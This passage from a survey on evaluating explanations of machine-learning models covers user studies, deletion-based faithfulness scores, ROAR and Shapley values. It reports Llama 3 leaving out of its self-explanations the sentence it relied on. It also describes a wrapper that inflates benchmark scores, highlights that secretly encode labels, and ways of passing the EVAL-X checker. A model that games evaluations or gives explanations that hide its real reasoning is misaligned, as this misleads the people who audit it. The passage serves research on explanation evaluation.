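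Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, had people classify photographs with help from an AI and its attribution maps. The maps were no more useful than showing people the most similar images from the training data. In telling dog breeds apart, people using the AI and its maps did worse than the AI alone. The maps' automatic scores correlated poorly with how well these teams performed. According to Baer and colleagues, participants in this study often succeeded even when a map marked the wrong area, which suggests that they could recognize what was in the picture without it.

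The other study avoided this problem by asking people to predict the AI's output rather than classify the image. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online. Some learned to predict an image classifier's output with the help of attribution maps, and others learned without them. All of them then predicted its output for new images without seeing any maps.

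One classifier was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. By the third session, people who had trained with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights regions of an image, correctly predicted its output 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had seen no explanations. On a set of everyday photographs, half of them misclassified, none of the six methods tested was better than no explanation, and Grad-CAM, the most useful method for the huskies and wolves, was the least useful.

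None of the faithfulness scores that Colin and colleagues examined predicted when a method would help. A better predictor seemed to be how hard it was for people to identify *what* in the highlighted region mattered. This fits the experiment with the curves. If a classifier relies on snow, a heatmap that highlights the snow makes this clear. But if the classifier mistakes one object for another, the heatmap shows readers where the important pixels are without showing them what went wrong.

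Unlike these studies, the 2026 experiment found that correctness does matter, but it changed correctness alone, over a wide range, and measured it against a known truth. The methods compared in 2021 also differed in how their maps looked and how complicated they were, their scores were often close together, and those scores only estimated correctness. The results are compatible if large errors in an explanation harm understanding while the differences in score between published methods are too small or too unreliable to matter. The 2021 studies are more relevant to someone choosing between methods by their scores, because they tested that situation. Even the 2026 experiment, with about fifty people in each group, could not establish whether a true difference of 15 percentage points in overlap affected participants.

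### Inferring what an explanation does not contain

Readers have to work out a lot from a heatmap. Other explanations are easier to read, but people draw conclusions from them about things the explanations don't cover. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They used decision trees and logistic regression, which are simple enough to read directly, so that every explanation was perfectly faithful to the model. Any misunderstanding therefore had to come from how people read the explanations.

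The models predicted a person's risk of a chronic disease, and each participant saw four types of explanation: a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall, a decision surface (a map of how one person's prediction would change as two measurements varied), a counterfactual, and the structure of the model itself. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it could settle and one that it could not, choosing between "true", "false" and "cannot infer".

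On statements the explanation could settle, 85% of participants were right with the decision surface, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model's structure. They did much worse on statements it could not settle. For example, the importance chart could not settle whether a higher BMI and insulin level would increase the predicted risk, because it showed how much these measurements mattered but not in which direction. Participants did best on these statements with counterfactuals, where 39% correctly answered "cannot infer", compared with the 33% expected from guessing at random among the three answers.

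People who were good at reading what the explanations contained were no better at recognizing what the explanations left out. For the importance chart and the model's structure, those who wrongly thought they could infer the answer were more confident than those who saw that they couldn't. Xuan and colleagues conclude that the easier an explanation is to understand, the more likely people are to over-interpret it. The evidence for this link is weaker than the evidence for over-interpretation in general, because each type of explanation was tested with different statements, and some may have been harder than others. The error rates may also be somewhat inflated, since people taking a test tend to assume that its questions have answers.

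These mistakes are easy to make in the loan example. Our first applicant learns from an attribution that her two years in the job lowered her score by one point. She may conclude that every further year will help a little, but the model adds nothing until she reaches five. If she sees only the counterfactual with an income of 4,500, she may conclude that her income lowered her score more than anything else did, although it lowered the score by two points and her postcode lowered it by three.

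### Why a second explanation is not enough

One remedy is to supply the missing information. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) proposed pairing explanations so that each clarifies what people tend to misread in the other. In their example, a patient has a high predicted risk of a heart attack. A feature attribution shows that cholesterol contributed most, so the patient may think that lowering cholesterol is enough. A counterfactual shows that the prediction would change with lower blood pressure and more exercise. On its own, the counterfactual could suggest that blood pressure and exercise matter most, but the attribution corrects this.

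They also proposed a measure of how much a second explanation Y adds to a first explanation X. If H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y and I(X;Y) is the amount the two have in common, the gain is

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X;Y)

The gain should be large, but the two explanations need some overlap, or readers won't be able to connect them. The paper left user tests to future work, so this was another formal criterion that nobody had compared with what readers conclude.

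Some of the same researchers did test additional explanations on people, with discouraging results. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each interviewee saw three explanations, one at a time: a feature attribution, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how one applicant's score would change if a single feature changed. They answered the same four questions about each, although no single explanation contained enough information to answer all four.

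All nine participants correctly read what each explanation contained. But seven took the features in the counterfactual to be the most important, and all nine ranked the features by the shape of their curves. Four assumed that an attribution showed what would happen if a feature increased. When an explanation lacked the information they needed, participants made an assumption about how it worked and reasoned from that, and rarely concluded that the information was missing. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", after a term from software engineering for a simplification that works only until the user needs to know one of the details it hides.

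The interviewees then saw all three explanations on one screen, which contained the answers to all four questions. This often did not help, because they tended to stick with the explanation they found most intuitive and use the others to confirm it. One person had ranked the features by their curves, saw that the attribution seemed to agree, and took this as proof that the curves could be read that way. Another found the attribution confusing and ignored it.

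Finally, the interviewees could question a chatbot that gave whichever type of explanation suited the question. One interviewee read an attribution, which does rank features by importance, and still said that the important features were the ones in the counterfactual. The attribution provided the right information but no reason to doubt the earlier inference, since a reader who believes that both explanations show importance can easily accept both.

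### Telling readers where the scope ends

This led Xuan and colleagues to build a chatbot that first corrects the inference. When someone asks a question that the explanation on the screen can't answer, the chatbot says so and gives the reason. For example, it might explain that a curve shows what happens when one feature changes, but not how much that feature contributed to the current score. It then shows an explanation that does answer the question.

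They tested the chatbot online with 316 people, who saw either feature attributions or curves. A third got only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. Another third could question a limited version of the chatbot, which flagged out-of-scope questions but gave no second explanation. The rest used the full version. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

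| What participants had been given | Recognized out-of-scope questions: attribution | Recognized out-of-scope questions: curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that stated the scope | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that stated the scope and added a second explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Stating the scope roughly doubled the share of out-of-scope questions that people recognized, and adding a suitable second explanation raised it further. People who used either chatbot had learned something that carried over to new cases. With attributions, they also improved on the questions that the explanation could settle, from 68% to about 80%. If they had only learned that "cannot tell" was often the right answer, they should have done worse on those questions.

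The short note also described what the explanation showed but did not do nearly as well, perhaps because the chatbot responded to what people were trying to find out. It had to do this often, since more than three quarters of the questions people asked it were out of scope. People who used a chatbot also spent about six minutes longer on the study, which may account for some of the benefit.

No group in the online study received additional explanations without a statement of scope. The claim that more explanations alone do not correct a misreading therefore rests on the nine interviews, which show how the correction can fail but not how often. The test also counted unsupported inferences rather than false beliefs. For example, a reader who infers from a feature's steep curve that it is the most important feature has misread the explanation but may be right about the model.

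Even with the full chatbot, people missed more than a third of the out-of-scope questions. The chatbot also relied on the researchers' list of what each explanation can and cannot support, which included misreadings they had seen in the interviews, so it will probably work best for mistakes that somebody has already noticed.

Providers may have little incentive to state the scope of their explanations. Participants who were told only about the limits of the attributions they saw rated the explanations as less detailed than participants who saw the same attributions without being told. A company that judged its explanations by customer ratings would have a reason to leave the limits out.

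### Data scientists make similar mistakes

Most of these participants were laypeople, but Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists and other machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company as they examined a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Some used SHAP, a popular feature-attribution tool. The others used a model whose workings can be plotted one feature at a time.

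The researchers had planted four faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average. The model's predictions then jumped at age 38, and the charts showed this correctly. Only four of the 11 participants noticed something wrong, and no other planted fault was noticed by more of them. One participant who saw the jump said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This participant took the correct chart as a reason to accept the pattern rather than investigate it.

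In a follow-up survey of 197 practitioners, only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score meant in a chart explaining a single prediction, and 1.9% could do so for a chart explaining the whole model. About half did not understand these charts at all, although they all had access to a tutorial.

For about half of the participants, the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they paid some attention to the content. But they were no more likely than the others to voice suspicions, and they rated the model just as ready for deployment. Participants with more experience in machine learning tended to be more sceptical about deploying it.

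Everyone in the survey had an interpretability tool, so it could not show whether they would have been better off without one. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in a later experiment, *Interpretability Gone Bad*, which gave 119 practitioners questions about a dataset and a model. Those who had charts from interpretability tools spent about a fifth as much time as those who had no tools, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools, which the researchers had hoped would make people think harder, did not help either.

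This is better evidence of harm than the experiment with the curves, because it includes a group without explanations. But it doesn't necessarily show that the charts directly gave people false beliefs. Kaur and colleagues attribute the result to people's tendency to stop once they have an answer that seems good enough. A chart supplies such an answer quickly, so people may have skipped the checks that would have shown them it was wrong.

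### The illusion of explanatory depth

People would be more likely to keep checking if they noticed that they didn't understand, but psychologists have found that they often don't notice. Most people believe they know how a bicycle works, then rate their knowledge lower once someone asks them to explain it. This initial overestimate is called the illusion of explanatory depth.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion in people who were using SHAP. They asked 107 online participants to imagine that they were lending money through a website, where an AI predicted the risk that each borrower would default. The participants rated their understanding of the AI on a scale from 1 to 7 at five points:

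| When they gave the rating | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP explanations | 4.75 |
| After describing in writing how the AI worked | 4.61 |
| After answering eight questions about its predictions | 4.63 |
| After seeing how many they got right | 3.64 |

The participants answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. So they had learned something, but much less than they thought. They were not tested before they saw the explanations, so it is unclear how much of this small advantage came from SHAP and how much they had already learned from the predictions alone.

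Most people would lower their rating after seeing a bad result, so the fall at the end is less informative than how little the rating moved before then. In a second group of 40 people, who took part by video call with a researcher, the mean fell from 4.60 to 3.95 as soon as they had to write down how the AI worked. They spent about eleven minutes on this, compared with under seven for the online group, so careful explaining may be enough to expose the illusion. If Chromik and colleagues had only asked their online participants for a rating before and after the explanations, as many user studies do, they would have concluded that SHAP improved people's understanding, without learning how little these people could predict.

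## Scores based on deleting parts of the input

Many faithfulness scores measure how much a model's output changes when a researcher deletes the words or pixels that an explanation marks as important. These scores take little computation.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two scores of this kind for models that classify texts. The explanation is a set of highlighted words. Let x be the whole text, r the highlighted words, and m the model's confidence in the label it gave to x. Then

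comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

A good explanation should score high on comprehensiveness, because the model should lose confidence without the words it relied on. It should score low on sufficiency, despite the name, because the model should stay almost as confident with only those words.

Suppose a model is 90% confident that the review "Thin plot but superb acting" is positive, and the explanation highlights "superb". The model's confidence falls to 35% when "superb" is deleted and to 85% when only "superb" is kept. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, which are both good scores because a high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency are good. If the explanation had highlighted "plot" instead, confidence might have fallen only to 88% without that word and to 50% with that word alone. The scores would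 then be 0.02 and 0.40, which are much worse.

For methods that give every word a number instead of highlighting a few, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results. On film reviews, random numbers scored 0.06 for comprehensiveness and 0.33 for sufficiency. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, scored 0.19 and 0.09. So in ordinary use, the scores distinguish a serious method from a random one.

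Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can favour different explanations. Suppose a model rates the review "Not bad, and superb acting" 90% positive. Deleting "not" might cut the model's confidence to 40%, because "bad" is no longer negated, while deleting "superb" might cut it only to 70%. But keeping only "superb" might leave the confidence at 90%, while keeping only "not" might reduce it to 30%. Highlighting "not" would then score better on comprehensiveness, and highlighting "superb" would score better on sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that the two scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. DeYoung and colleagues presented their scores as a starting point, and preferred to call their table of results a "results board" rather than a leaderboard.

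### Deleted inputs are unlike the training data

Both scores assume that confidence falls because the model has lost evidence. But deleting words can also leave text that hardly anyone would write, such as "Thin plot but acting". Because training shapes a model's behaviour on inputs like those in the training data, its output on other inputs, which researchers call out-of-distribution, can be almost arbitrary. A drop in confidence may therefore only mean that the text is unusual.

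Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image classifier identified 76.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour. New copies of the classifier trained on similarly damaged photographs got 63.5% right. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the useful information, and the original classifier failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

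In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) think this argument is incomplete. They point out that, for one particular trained model, removing the words undoubtedly caused the drop. A model trained on damaged inputs would be a different model, so how it would have behaved is a separate question.

Their own objection is that the scores then depend on things nobody meant to measure. They imagine a model that classifies single words as positive or negative. To delete a word, a researcher replaces it with a blank symbol that never appeared in training, so the model's output for the blank depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers training started from. Say the model is 95% confident that "superb" is positive. If it happens to give the blank 50%, comprehensiveness is 0.45, a good score.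 If a second training run produces a model that treats every real word identically but gives the blank 90%, comprehensiveness is 0.05, a terrible score. People expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from data, but the difference between these scores has nothing to do with what the model learned.

### A wrapper that raises the scores

If a model's behaviour on damaged texts is arbitrary, a developer can choose how it behaves on them. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* with a wrapper, a program around an existing model that controls how each input is handled. Earlier researchers had built similar wrappers to hide a model's bias. This one changes the explanations' scores without changing the explanations.

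For film reviews, it works as follows:

1. The researchers take every training review and make two more texts from it, one with only the highlighted 10% of words and one with everything else.
2. They train a second network, the detector, to tell five cases apart: a whole review, the highlights for "positive" or for "negative", and the remainder after deleting the highlights for either label.
3. If the detector reports a whole review, the wrapper passes it to the original model and returns the usual prediction and highlights.
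4. If it reports highlights, the wrapper returns 100% confidence in the matching label.
5. If it reports a remainder, the wrapper returns 0% confidence in that label.

The model still gives "Thin plot but superb acting" a 90% probability of being positive, with "superb" highlighted. But it now gives "superb" alone 100% and "Thin plot but acting" 0%. Comprehensiveness rises from 0.55 to 0.90, and sufficiency improves from 0.05 to −0.10. These are the best possible scores for a model that gives the whole review 90%.

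Hsia and colleagues tested highlights from several sources, including attention, which highlights words the network gives a large internal weight, and integrated gradients, which highlights words to which the output is sensitive. They also reversed the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both scores.

| Source of the highlights | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency (reversed), original | Sufficiency (reversed), wrapped |
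|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

The last row is the most damaging because random highlights, which contain no information about the model, outscore every unwrapped method on both measures once they are wrapped.

Sufficiency improved less because it had less room to improve. The original model was 86% confident on average when it received only the highlights. It was 78% confident without them, so comprehensiveness could rise much more. With the sign of sufficiency reversed, the two scores can add up to at most 1, and wrapped LIME reached that maximum on a set of yes-or-no questions about long Wikipedia passages. The detector for those questions was right 99.8% of the time, compared with 85% to 94% for film reviews.

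Accuracy on whole texts stayed the same on both of these datasets. It fell by at most 1.5 points on two of the other three, presumably because the detector sometimes misclassified whole texts as fragments.

Users submit whole reviews, and on these the wrapped and unwrapped models give the same labels and the same highlights. A user learns exactly as much from one as from the other, although their comprehensiveness scores are 0.18 and 0.89. The scores do reflect a real difference, since deleting "superb" destroys the wrapped model's confidence, but this doesn't help anybody who wants to understand the model's decisions on whole reviews.

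### Highlights that work as a code

The wrapper is deliberate, but some models learn to produce explanations that score well without informing anyone, even when their developers want the explanations to be good. This can happen in models with a selector and a predictor, like the one whose selector passed on only the word "disappointed" from a review of a film about Iran. Developers often train the two parts together and penalize long selections.

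In an example from Hsia and colleagues, the selector reads a whole film review, decides whether it is positive, and highlights a full stop if it is and a comma if it isn't. The predictor learns this code and recovers the selector's decision every time. Researchers call this encoding, because the choice of features conveys the answer even though the features themselves contain no evidence for it. Sufficiency is perfect because the predictor uses only the highlighted mark. A reader who trusted the highlight would wrongly conclude that the model classifies reviews by their punctuation.

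Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that this kind of training favours encoding. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the selector can assign one feature to each label and highlight the feature assigned to the correct label. The predictor then makes no mistakes and the penalty applies to only one feature, so no solution that highlights more features can do better.

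This also happens in practice. A code for the ten digits needs only ten symbols, and each image in a standard collection of handwritten digits has 784 pixels to choose from. Jethani and colleagues trained a published method, L2X, to select a single pixel from each image, and its predictor identified 96% of the digits from that pixel.

A subtler form of encoding leaves out features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. If a patient's level of troponin is abnormal, which is a sign of heart injury, a heart scan best predicts survival, but if the level is normal, a chest X-ray might be more useful. A selector can highlight the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others without ever highlighting troponin. The predictor can then infer from the image it receives whether troponin was abnormal, but a doctor reading the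 explanations would think troponin played no part.

### EVAL-X and two ways past it

Jethani and colleagues proposed grading explanations with a separate network, EVAL-X, to catch encoding. They train it on inputs from which they have deleted each feature with a probability of one half. Random deletions can't encode the label, so the network has to learn what the remaining values imply about it. The researchers then give EVAL-X only the features that an explanation highlights and count how often it predicts the label correctly.

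Given only the single pixels that L2X selected, EVAL-X identified 11.4% of the digits, about as many as by guessing. The researchers also built their own explanation method, REAL-X, which trains its selector with a predictor that has learned from random deletions. With REAL-X's selections, accuracy was 93.8% using its own predictor and 86.7% using EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the highlights from four methods on 50 chest X-rays, and REAL-X came first almost every time. They judged whether the highlights would be enough for a diagnosis, so their rankings are evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness.

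In tests on film reviews, Hsia and colleagues used two methods to produce encodings that EVAL-X did not detect. They counted an encoding as detected if EVAL-X's accuracy fell more than 10% below the ordinary model's 92.5%.

One method runs the ordinary model to get a label, then uses word counts to highlight the words in the review that are most typical of training reviews with that label. EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the time with ten highlighted words, just enough to pass, and 92.4% with a hundred.

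The other way is to choose the highlight with EVAL-X itself. Someone with access to it can try the words of a review one by one and highlight any word for which it returns the desired label. A single word is then enough to match the ordinary model's accuracy. For the case without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of EVAL-X, which is easy because its training procedure and data are known, and used their votes to choose the words. Highlights chosen this way passed if they had 50 words or more.

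Typical words are a less absurd code than punctuation, since "superb" is evidence that a review is positive. However, the model affects these highlights only through its final answer. Two models that reached the same label for completely different reasons would get identical highlights and scores. Hase and colleagues had already objected that EVAL-X is not the model people want to understand, so its evaluation may not apply to that model.

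### A formal definition of encoding

These examples left it unclear what exactly counts as encoding. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define it by comparing two probabilities. Suppose an explanation shows the features v, with values a. The explanation method encodes if, for some of the explanations it actually gives,

P(label | v has values a, and the method chose to show v) ≠ P(label | v has values a)

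The choice of features carries information about the label that their values don't. In the punctuation example, a reader can determine a review's label from the selector's choice to highlight a full stop, even though the full stop itself is no evidence of the label.

One of their examples uses three coin flips, which can be restated as facts about loan applicants. Suppose a lender judges applicants with a job by their income and pensioners by their savings. If the deciding fact (income or savings) is high, the lender approves the loan 90% of the time, and otherwise 10%. Half of all applicants have a job, half have a high income and half have high savings, and these three facts are independent of each other. The explanation shows only the deciding fact, so it might read "high income".

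Among applicants with a high income, 90% of those with a job and 50% of the pensioners get a loan, which makes 70% overall. But among applicants whose explanation is "high income", 90% get one, because the lender gives that explanation only to people with a job. This differs from the overall 70%, so the explanation encodes. It omits the applicant's employment status, although that determined which fact affected the decision.

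Puli and colleagues then ask how well existing scores deal with encoding. They use a finer version of EVAL-X, the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the true label. Zero would be perfect, and guessing 50% every time gives −0.69. Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from this:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information about the label in the choice of features, beyond their values)

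They set α to 20. With a perfect evaluator, the lender's possible explanations would score as follows:

| What the explanation shows | EVAL-X | Penalty | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment status and the deciding fact | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Only the deciding fact (encodes) | −0.44 | 2.04 | −2.48 |
| Always income | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always employment status | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

EVAL-X ranks the complete explanation highest, and Puli and colleagues prove that, with a perfect evaluator, the explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. This doesn't contradict Hsia and colleagues, who measured accuracy, or how often the evaluator's top guess was right. Accuracy ignores how confident the evaluator is, so an explanation that encodes can reach the highest possible accuracy but still fall short of the best score when confidence is counted.

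But the guarantee disappears if explanations have to be short, as they usually do. When the lender may show only one fact, the encoding explanation has the best EVAL-X score in the table. Puli and colleagues found the same problem in REAL-X, the method designed to prevent encoding. They used images made of four patches, in which the colour determined which of two animal pictures counted, and let REAL-X show only one patch. It always showed the animal picture that counted, so it never showed the colour.

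STRIPE-X ranks every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does, provided that α is large enough and the estimates are accurate. This makes it good for detecting encoding but questionable as an objective to optimize. In the table, an explanation that always gives the applicant's employment status scores far higher than the encoding one, even though employment status alone reveals nothing about who gets a loan. The estimates can also be inaccurate, and when α is large, even a small error in the penalty can ruin the score of an explanation that doesn't encode.

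Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short reviews that described the writer's day with one adjective and the film with another. A final sentence either confirmed this or told the reader to swap the adjectives. They asked the model to judge the film and list all the words it had relied on. For more than 70% of the reviews, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the final sentence, which determined which adjective applied. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78. The reviews were artificial and the test covered only one model, from 2024, but they had explicitly told it not to leave anything out.

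Later work has tried to prevent encoding during training. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, focus on the blank that replaces a deleted feature. In their example, a café's profit depends on sales of hot drinks in cold weather and of iced drinks in warm weather. A selector can blank out the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor learns that a blank means "warm". The explanation then treats temperature as unimportant on warm days, even though it is always important. Ellinson and colleagues prove that training with a fixed blank can favour leaving out such features.

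They replace deleted values with random ones drawn from the rest of the data, so that a deleted temperature looks like any other temperature. They found no encoding in their experiments. Strictly, the guarantee requires random values that fit the remaining features, but they draw values without regard to those features to save effort. A predictor could in principle learn to spot unlikely combinations, but this is much harder than recognizing a blank.

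### Is this just cheating?

One objection to the wrapper is that no honest researcher would use it. Exams are useful even though people can cheat on them. Likewise, the possibility of a wrapper may not matter much if researchers only apply the scores to methods designed in good faith.

Hsia and colleagues reply that people publish a benchmark so that others will try to score well on it. To reduce errors on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, researchers had to make real advances in computer vision. A benchmark is useful only if working to improve the score brings about the improvement that people wanted. Hsia and colleagues don't require the score to be a perfect measure, and they accept that accuracy on ImageNet leaves out much of what people want from an image classifier.

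But even without a wrapper, an honest researcher will look for the highlights that score best, and that search alone can exploit a model's odd reactions to damaged texts. Hase and colleagues tried a crude search that draws up to about a thousand random sets of words per text and keeps the set with the best score. It beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. On a task about pairs of sentences, it scored −0.02, compared with 0.20 for LIME (lower is better).

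When they repeated this with a model that had learned to handle deleted words, the search only reached 0.15. They think that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a set of words that pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. Nobody cheated in the case of the single-pixel digits either, since ordinary training produced the code. The wrapper shows how far the scores can rise, but honest work also tends to raise them.

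Hsia and colleagues don't conclude that every such score must fail. They compare the situation to privacy research, where people proposed and criticized many formal definitions before arriving at differential privacy. Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's data may change the probability of any published result by at most a fixed factor.

Differential privacy remains useful when developers optimize for it because its limit holds whatever an attacker already knows, and tightening that limit directly reduces what anyone can learn about a person. A developer can raise a comprehensiveness score without improving the explanations, by changing the model's outputs for texts that no user will submit. A better definition might fix this for a narrow notion, such as which words a decision depends on, and Hsia and colleagues hope for no more than that. But an explanation has to leave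 its reader with true beliefs, which depend partly on the reader, whereas differential privacy only has to limit what people can learn.

### Retraining and training on masked inputs

Researchers have proposed two main fixes for the out-of-distribution problem. In ROAR ("remove and retrain"), Hooker and colleagues delete the pixels rated most important from every training and test image, then train a new model from scratch. If the new model is much less accurate, the deleted pixels probably contained important information.

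"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tests ROAR (remove and retrain), a method that deletes the features ranked most important and retrains the model before measuring its accuracy. The first test used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and a ranking that deliberately put the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the useless features were deleted, so the worst possible ranking looked respectable. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all twelve were gone. On photographs, several popular attribution methods did no better under ROAR than random rankings.

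Retraining also defeats the wrapper, because the new model doesn't include it. But people wanted the original model explained, and the new one may rely on features that the original ignored. If two features contain the same information, deleting one may not lower the new model's accuracy at all. ROAR also misses some encoding. For the lender who judges people by income or savings, deleting the deciding fact leaves nothing that predicts the outcome, so ROAR gives the encoding explanation a perfect score in Puli and colleagues' analysis.

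Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR also gives higher scores to certain shapes. Deleting a random half of the pixels in photographs of birds left retrained models with 71% accuracy, while deleting one random rectangle of the same total area left them with 28%. ROAR therefore scores the rectangle as a far better explanation, though neither choice of pixels depends on the model.

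Blurring an attribution map makes the highlighted areas more compact, and it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The blur can't have added information about the model, because it uses only the map. Blurring also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons on a variant of ROAR that was meant to avoid some of its faults. A researcher who smoothed maps to make them easier to read could therefore unintentionally improve their method's ranking.

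Hase and colleagues' preferred fix is to train the model on texts with missing words from the start. For each training text, they add a copy with the same label in which a random 50% to 95% of the words are masked so the model can't use them. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words. The explanation scores often got worse. With random search, comprehensiveness fell on every dataset they reported, in one case from 0.56 to 0.32. They regard the lower scores as more trustworthy, since the higher ones were partly due to the models handling texts with missing words poorly.

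This seems the better fix, because researchers can test individual explanations on the same model that makes the decisions. It has to happen during training, though, so a model already in use would have to be retrained. Hase and colleagues don't claim to have completely removed the influence of random starting values. Masked training also can't stop a dishonest developer from adding a wrapper afterwards, and an auditor could rule that out only by inspecting the system itself.

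*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness as requiring both that an attribution predict what happens when someone deletes or changes parts of the input and that the model have trained on changes of that kind. By this definition, a good deletion score does not establish faithfulness for a model without that training.

Researchers still use the original scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, to choose between methods. *CID* (2025) uses them to argue that its own method is more faithful on two medical datasets. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses them for language models because an earlier comparison with four other measures found that they favoured the more faithful explanations and were quick to compute. That comparison tested how often each measure rated a faithful explanation above a random one. This is a good reason to use the scores to rule out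 useless methods, but it doesn't show that they can identify the best of several methods all designed to score well.

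## Explanations backed by axioms, proofs and valid counterfactuals

Deletion scores only estimate how well an explanation matches a model, but some other explanations come with a mathematical guarantee. Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy a certain set of axioms, a sufficient reason comes with a proof, and anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual. These guarantees are harder to game than a score, but each concerns one particular question about the model, which may not be the reader's question.

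### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley studied how players who earn something together should divide it when some contribute more than others. Let N be the set of players and v(S) what a group S would earn on its own. A player i who joins S adds v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Shapley's rule imagines the players joining one at a time, and pays each player the average of what they add over all possible orders:

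φᵢ = Σ over groups S without i of [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

Shapley proved that only one rule for dividing a group's earnings among its players satisfies four axioms. The payments must add up to what the whole group earns. Two players who add the same amount as each other to any group they join must get the same payment, and a player who never adds anything must get nothing. If the group plays two games, each player's payment for both together must be the sum of the payments for each.

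To explain a model, researchers treat the features as players and usually take v(S) to be the model's average output when the features in S keep their values from the case at hand and the other features vary. The Shapley values then add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output. An exact calculation for thirty features would involve over a billion groups of features, so the SHAP tool estimates the values. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) found that on models where they could compute both, the tool's ranking of the features almost never matched the exact one. The conflicts described next arise with exact values, so better estimates would not remove them.

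### Sufficient reasons and relevant features

Let f be the model and v the case. A set of features X is a sufficient reason for the output f(v) if

for every input x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X) → f(x) = f(v)

and no smaller set contained in X has this property. A feature is relevant to the output if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and otherwise it is irrelevant.

The refusal of our first loan applicant has only one sufficient reason, her income and postcode together. Her two years in the job are therefore irrelevant to the refusal, although the attribution gave them minus one point. These results are consistent because the attribution explained her points, while the sufficient reason explains the refusal. But the two kinds of explanation can conflict when both explain the same output.

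### The smallest conflict

Suppose a bank uses a model that approves anyone who has a high income or no debts. Let x₁ = 1 mean a high income and x₂ = 1 mean debts. The model outputs 1, for approval, if x₁ = 1 or x₂ = 0. It approves an applicant who has both a high income and debts (x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1).

Her income is a sufficient reason, because the model approves everyone with x₁ = 1. Debts alone don't guarantee approval, since the model refuses people with debts and a low income, and the set of income and debts guarantees it but is not minimal. The only sufficient reason is therefore {x₁}, so x₂ is irrelevant.

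For the Shapley values, assume that all four combinations of income and debts are equally common. The averages are:

- v(∅) = 3/4, because the model approves three of the four combinations.
- v({x₁}) = 1, because it approves everyone with a high income.
- v({x₂}) = 1/2, because it approves one of the two combinations with debts.
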